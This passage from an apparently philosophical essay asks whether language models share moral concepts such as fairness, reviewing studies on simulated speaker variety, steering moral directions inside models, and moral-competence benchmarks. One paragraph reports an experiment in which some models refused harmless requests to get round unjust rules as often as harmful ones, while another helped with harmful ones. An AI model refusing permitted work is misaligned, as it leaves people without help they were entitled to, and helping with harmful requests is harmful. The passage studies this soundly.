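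On this view, GPT-4o's failed rhyme does not necessarily show that its correct explanation had no understanding behind it. The model may have had a sound mechanism for recognising rhymes that did not control what it wrote in the poem. Queloz and Beckmann accept that human brains also do many things at once, but argue that in people the abilities to explain, predict and apply usually go together, so we can safely infer one from another. For models, they would ask whether a sound mechanism reliably becomes active and controls the output.

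A defender of matching could use this suggestion to say that a model shares a concept with us when the mechanism that applies the usual criterion is in control. But then the model could share our concept of rhyme when it explains poems and lack it when it writes them. Someone who ties concepts to a public tradition of use avoids this result, because a speaker whose mechanisms are badly coordinated can still belong to the tradition.

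### How much simulated speakers vary

Researchers have also tested whether models reproduce the variation in people's criteria and associations. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used ten open models to simulate populations of speakers. Each model had seven billion parameters, which was small even then. In some runs they gave the model a different character each time, with an age, a home town and an occupation. In others they put an unrelated or scrambled sentence before the question, or raised the randomness of the output.

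One test asked which colour goes with a word such as "optimism", and each simulated speaker answered twice. If a person's two colours are much closer to each other than to other people's choices, people associate the word with different colours and are not just undecided. The researchers subtracted the distance between a person's two answers from the average distance between different people's answers, then divided by √2. Distances of 10 and 30 units, for example, would give a score of about 14. Real people averaged 15.82, and no model scored as high.

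The other test used Marti and colleagues' questions about animals and politicians, with their method of sorting answers into clusters. For real people, the estimated probability that a word had more than one cluster was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models were well below both figures, although a few reached the human level in some conditions. The models also did not show more variety for politicians than for animals. The simulated speakers disagreed with one another about as often as people do, or more often, but their disagreements seldom formed stable groups. Scrambled and unrelated sentences increased the variety more than invented characters did.

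Murthy and colleagues also compared models before and after alignment training, which uses preferences between answers to change how a model responds. The aligned versions generally showed less variety. The coin example shows how this could happen. The program first proposed equal and proportional splits half the time each, and after training on the labellers' scores it proposed equal splits 88% of the time. Two proposals chosen at random would differ 50% of the time before training and about 21% afterwards.

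The evidence about alignment is limited, even with ten models. Llama-Chat was the only model aligned with feedback from humans, and its unaligned counterpart gave too many invalid answers to be usable in either test. All the usable before-and-after pairs therefore involved preferences generated by other AI systems. It is also unclear whether the result holds for large current models.

A matching account that counted every association would imply that the simulated speakers share more concepts with one another than real people do. But the clusters are better evidence of conceptions than of concepts, so a model with little variety could still share the concept of a penguin with everyone. The loss of variety would matter more for a word like "fair". Gallie thought that people who contest such a word need some grasp of their rivals' criteria. If alignment training made a model give Ana's verdict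 every time, a useful test would be whether the model could still explain and predict Ben's.

### Changing a moral representation

Agreement in answers doesn't show what produces them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched 14 models for internal states that correspond to moral concerns, then altered those states. They took the concerns from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

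The researchers expanded a set of short moral scenarios to about 200 for each concern. They recorded a model's internal numbers at the end of each scenario, averaged them for the fairness scenarios, and subtracted the average for a set of contrasting ones. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. To "steer" the model, they added a multiple of this direction while it was working:

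new state = old state + *α* × fairness direction

A positive *α* pushes the model towards fairness and a negative one pushes it away. The researchers measured the effect with a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted in the expected direction, roughly in proportion to *α*. Steering also changed the models' answers about political ideology and general values in ways that fit findings about people.

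The directions were already present in models that had only learned to predict text. In every such model, they distinguished online posts about a given concern from comparison texts better than chance, although the researchers' minimum standard was low. Given one text from each group, a direction had to rank the two correctly at least 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Alignment training strengthened some directions and weakened others, depending on the model.

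Changing the state changes the judgements, so this is better evidence than matching answers are that something in the model works like a moral concept. It supports Piantadosi and Hill's advice to study internal states instead of arguing from how developers train a model. It does not settle whose concept the model has, because Yu and colleagues used a single direction for fairness. They note that recent versions of the theory divide fairness into equality, which is Ana's criterion, and proportionality, which is Ben's. Pushing a model along the single direction might move its judgements towards either criterion or give both more weight.

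Some of the directions found in learned models have parts. In one Llama model, for example, the features related to care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. A search for separate features for equality and proportionality would show whether a model distinguishes the two criteria, and whether "unfair" has anything in common across them.

The experiment is also limited because it shows only that an internal state influences moral judgements. The practical-role view also needs evidence about what those judgements influence. A model that rates fairness as more important on a questionnaire may still draft the same 60–40 proposal. Running the same intervention on an agent that has to propose and accept splits would test this directly.

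### Verdicts and conduct

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested language models' moral competence between 2020 and 2025. All but one asked models for verdicts on cases, and 52 compared the answers with a reference standard, such as the judgements of paid labellers or experts.

They think this kind of agreement is weak evidence. Reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so a model's score depends on whose answers the researchers treat as correct. A model that followed Ana's rule would match all four of her answers in the original coin cases but only one of Ben's. Combining many people's answers doesn't solve this problem, because the combined verdicts can be inconsistent or unreasonable. The coin classifier, for example, rejected every split even though each labeller accepted one.

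The test cases also make the task easier for the model because their writers have already picked out the relevant facts, such as that one partner did 60% of the work and received half the coins. In real life a person has to notice the facts that bear on fairness among many others. By Snoswell and colleagues' count, only one of the 69 papers gave models raw information from which they had to extract what was morally relevant. About half asked models to justify their verdicts, but none tested whether the justification was the real basis for the verdict.

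Researchers in Lazar's laboratory later generated 1,000 short cases and asked models to list the morally relevant features. They then hid the same cases among irrelevant details or in a long chat, and the models still listed much the same features. Lazar concludes that the ability to notice what matters in written cases "basically seems solved", but he says the test may be too easy.

Lazar's group also re-examined a benchmark called MoReBench, for which philosophers had written detailed criteria for a good analysis of each case. The best models' analyses had met about 60% to 70% of these criteria. When the group asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had done, the best score rose to 89%. Lazar takes this to show that models can match experts at reasoning about written cases.

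This is evidence that models know which considerations bear on a moral word, including opposing ones. It doesn't show that they apply the word by any particular person's criterion. A good analysis of Ana and Ben's quarrel would mention both equality and contribution, and either of them could write it.

None of these results shows that a model acts on its verdicts. Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and most of his group's work concerns the ability. Snoswell and colleagues go further and say that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will behave accordingly. They cite two studies from 2024 in support, but their own survey did not measure behaviour.

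One experiment Lazar describes comes closer to testing conduct. The researchers used real cases from internet forums to generate requests for help getting round a rule, and varied whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. Where it did not, helping would have harmed nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok also failed to distinguish between the cases, but it helped with most requests, including harmful ones. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar attributes the needless refusals to how developers train the models, not to a lack of ability.

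To find out what role "unjust" plays for such a model, researchers would have to collect its verdict on each rule as well as its decision about whether to help. If it called a rule unjust and still refused to help anyone avoid the rule, the verdict would not be guiding its decision in that case. They could then change the verdict, for instance by steering the model or adding a fact about the rule, and see whether the decision changed too.

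A gap between what the model judges and what it does would not by itself show that it lacks the concept, just as it did not for Dora, who called a division unfair and took the coins anyway. Such a gap counts against sharing the concept only if sharing requires each speaker to respond to the word in the usual way, rather than just requiring that the word have that role in the speaker's community.

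### Holding the role fixed

None of these experiments involves two models that give a word the same practical role but apply it by different criteria. Researchers could run such an experiment with learned models, because they can train a word's role and its criteria separately, which they could hardly do with people.

A test could start with four copies of one language model and a new word, "tavo", to reduce the influence of what the model has read about fairness. Two copies would learn to apply the word to equal splits and two to proportional ones. In each pair, one copy would also learn to refuse any split that isn't tavo, ask for another and answer objections, while the other would only record its verdict. The table shows which copies would share a concept of tavo on three of the accounts, assuming that all four learned the word from one source.

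| Two copies with | Matching account | Practical role of each speaker | Common origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same response and different criteria | no | yes | yes |
| The same criterion and different responses | yes | no | yes |
| Different criteria and different responses | no | no | yes |

To choose between these predictions, the researchers would need evidence of a shared concept that doesn't assume any of the accounts is true. They could let two copies argue and see whether each uses the other's claims about tavo as premises. They could also persuade a copy to change its criterion, then ask it whether its old verdicts were false or only used the word in another sense. But the copies were trained on a great deal of text about how people argue and change their minds, and might simply reproduce it.

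Researchers could also test the copies by steering, which relies less on the copies' answers. Because the copies began as the same model, a direction found in one may still work in another. The researchers could find the internal state that accompanies "not tavo" in the copy that objects to unequal splits, and add it to the copy that objects to disproportionate ones. If the second copy then objected to a proportional split, the two copies' objections would have a common internal cause despite their different criteria. A defender of matching could reply that this cause is only a disposition to object, which Ana and Ben also have in common when the coins are muddy. The researchers would therefore have to include such complaints and check whether the state that transfers is specific to how much each partner gets.
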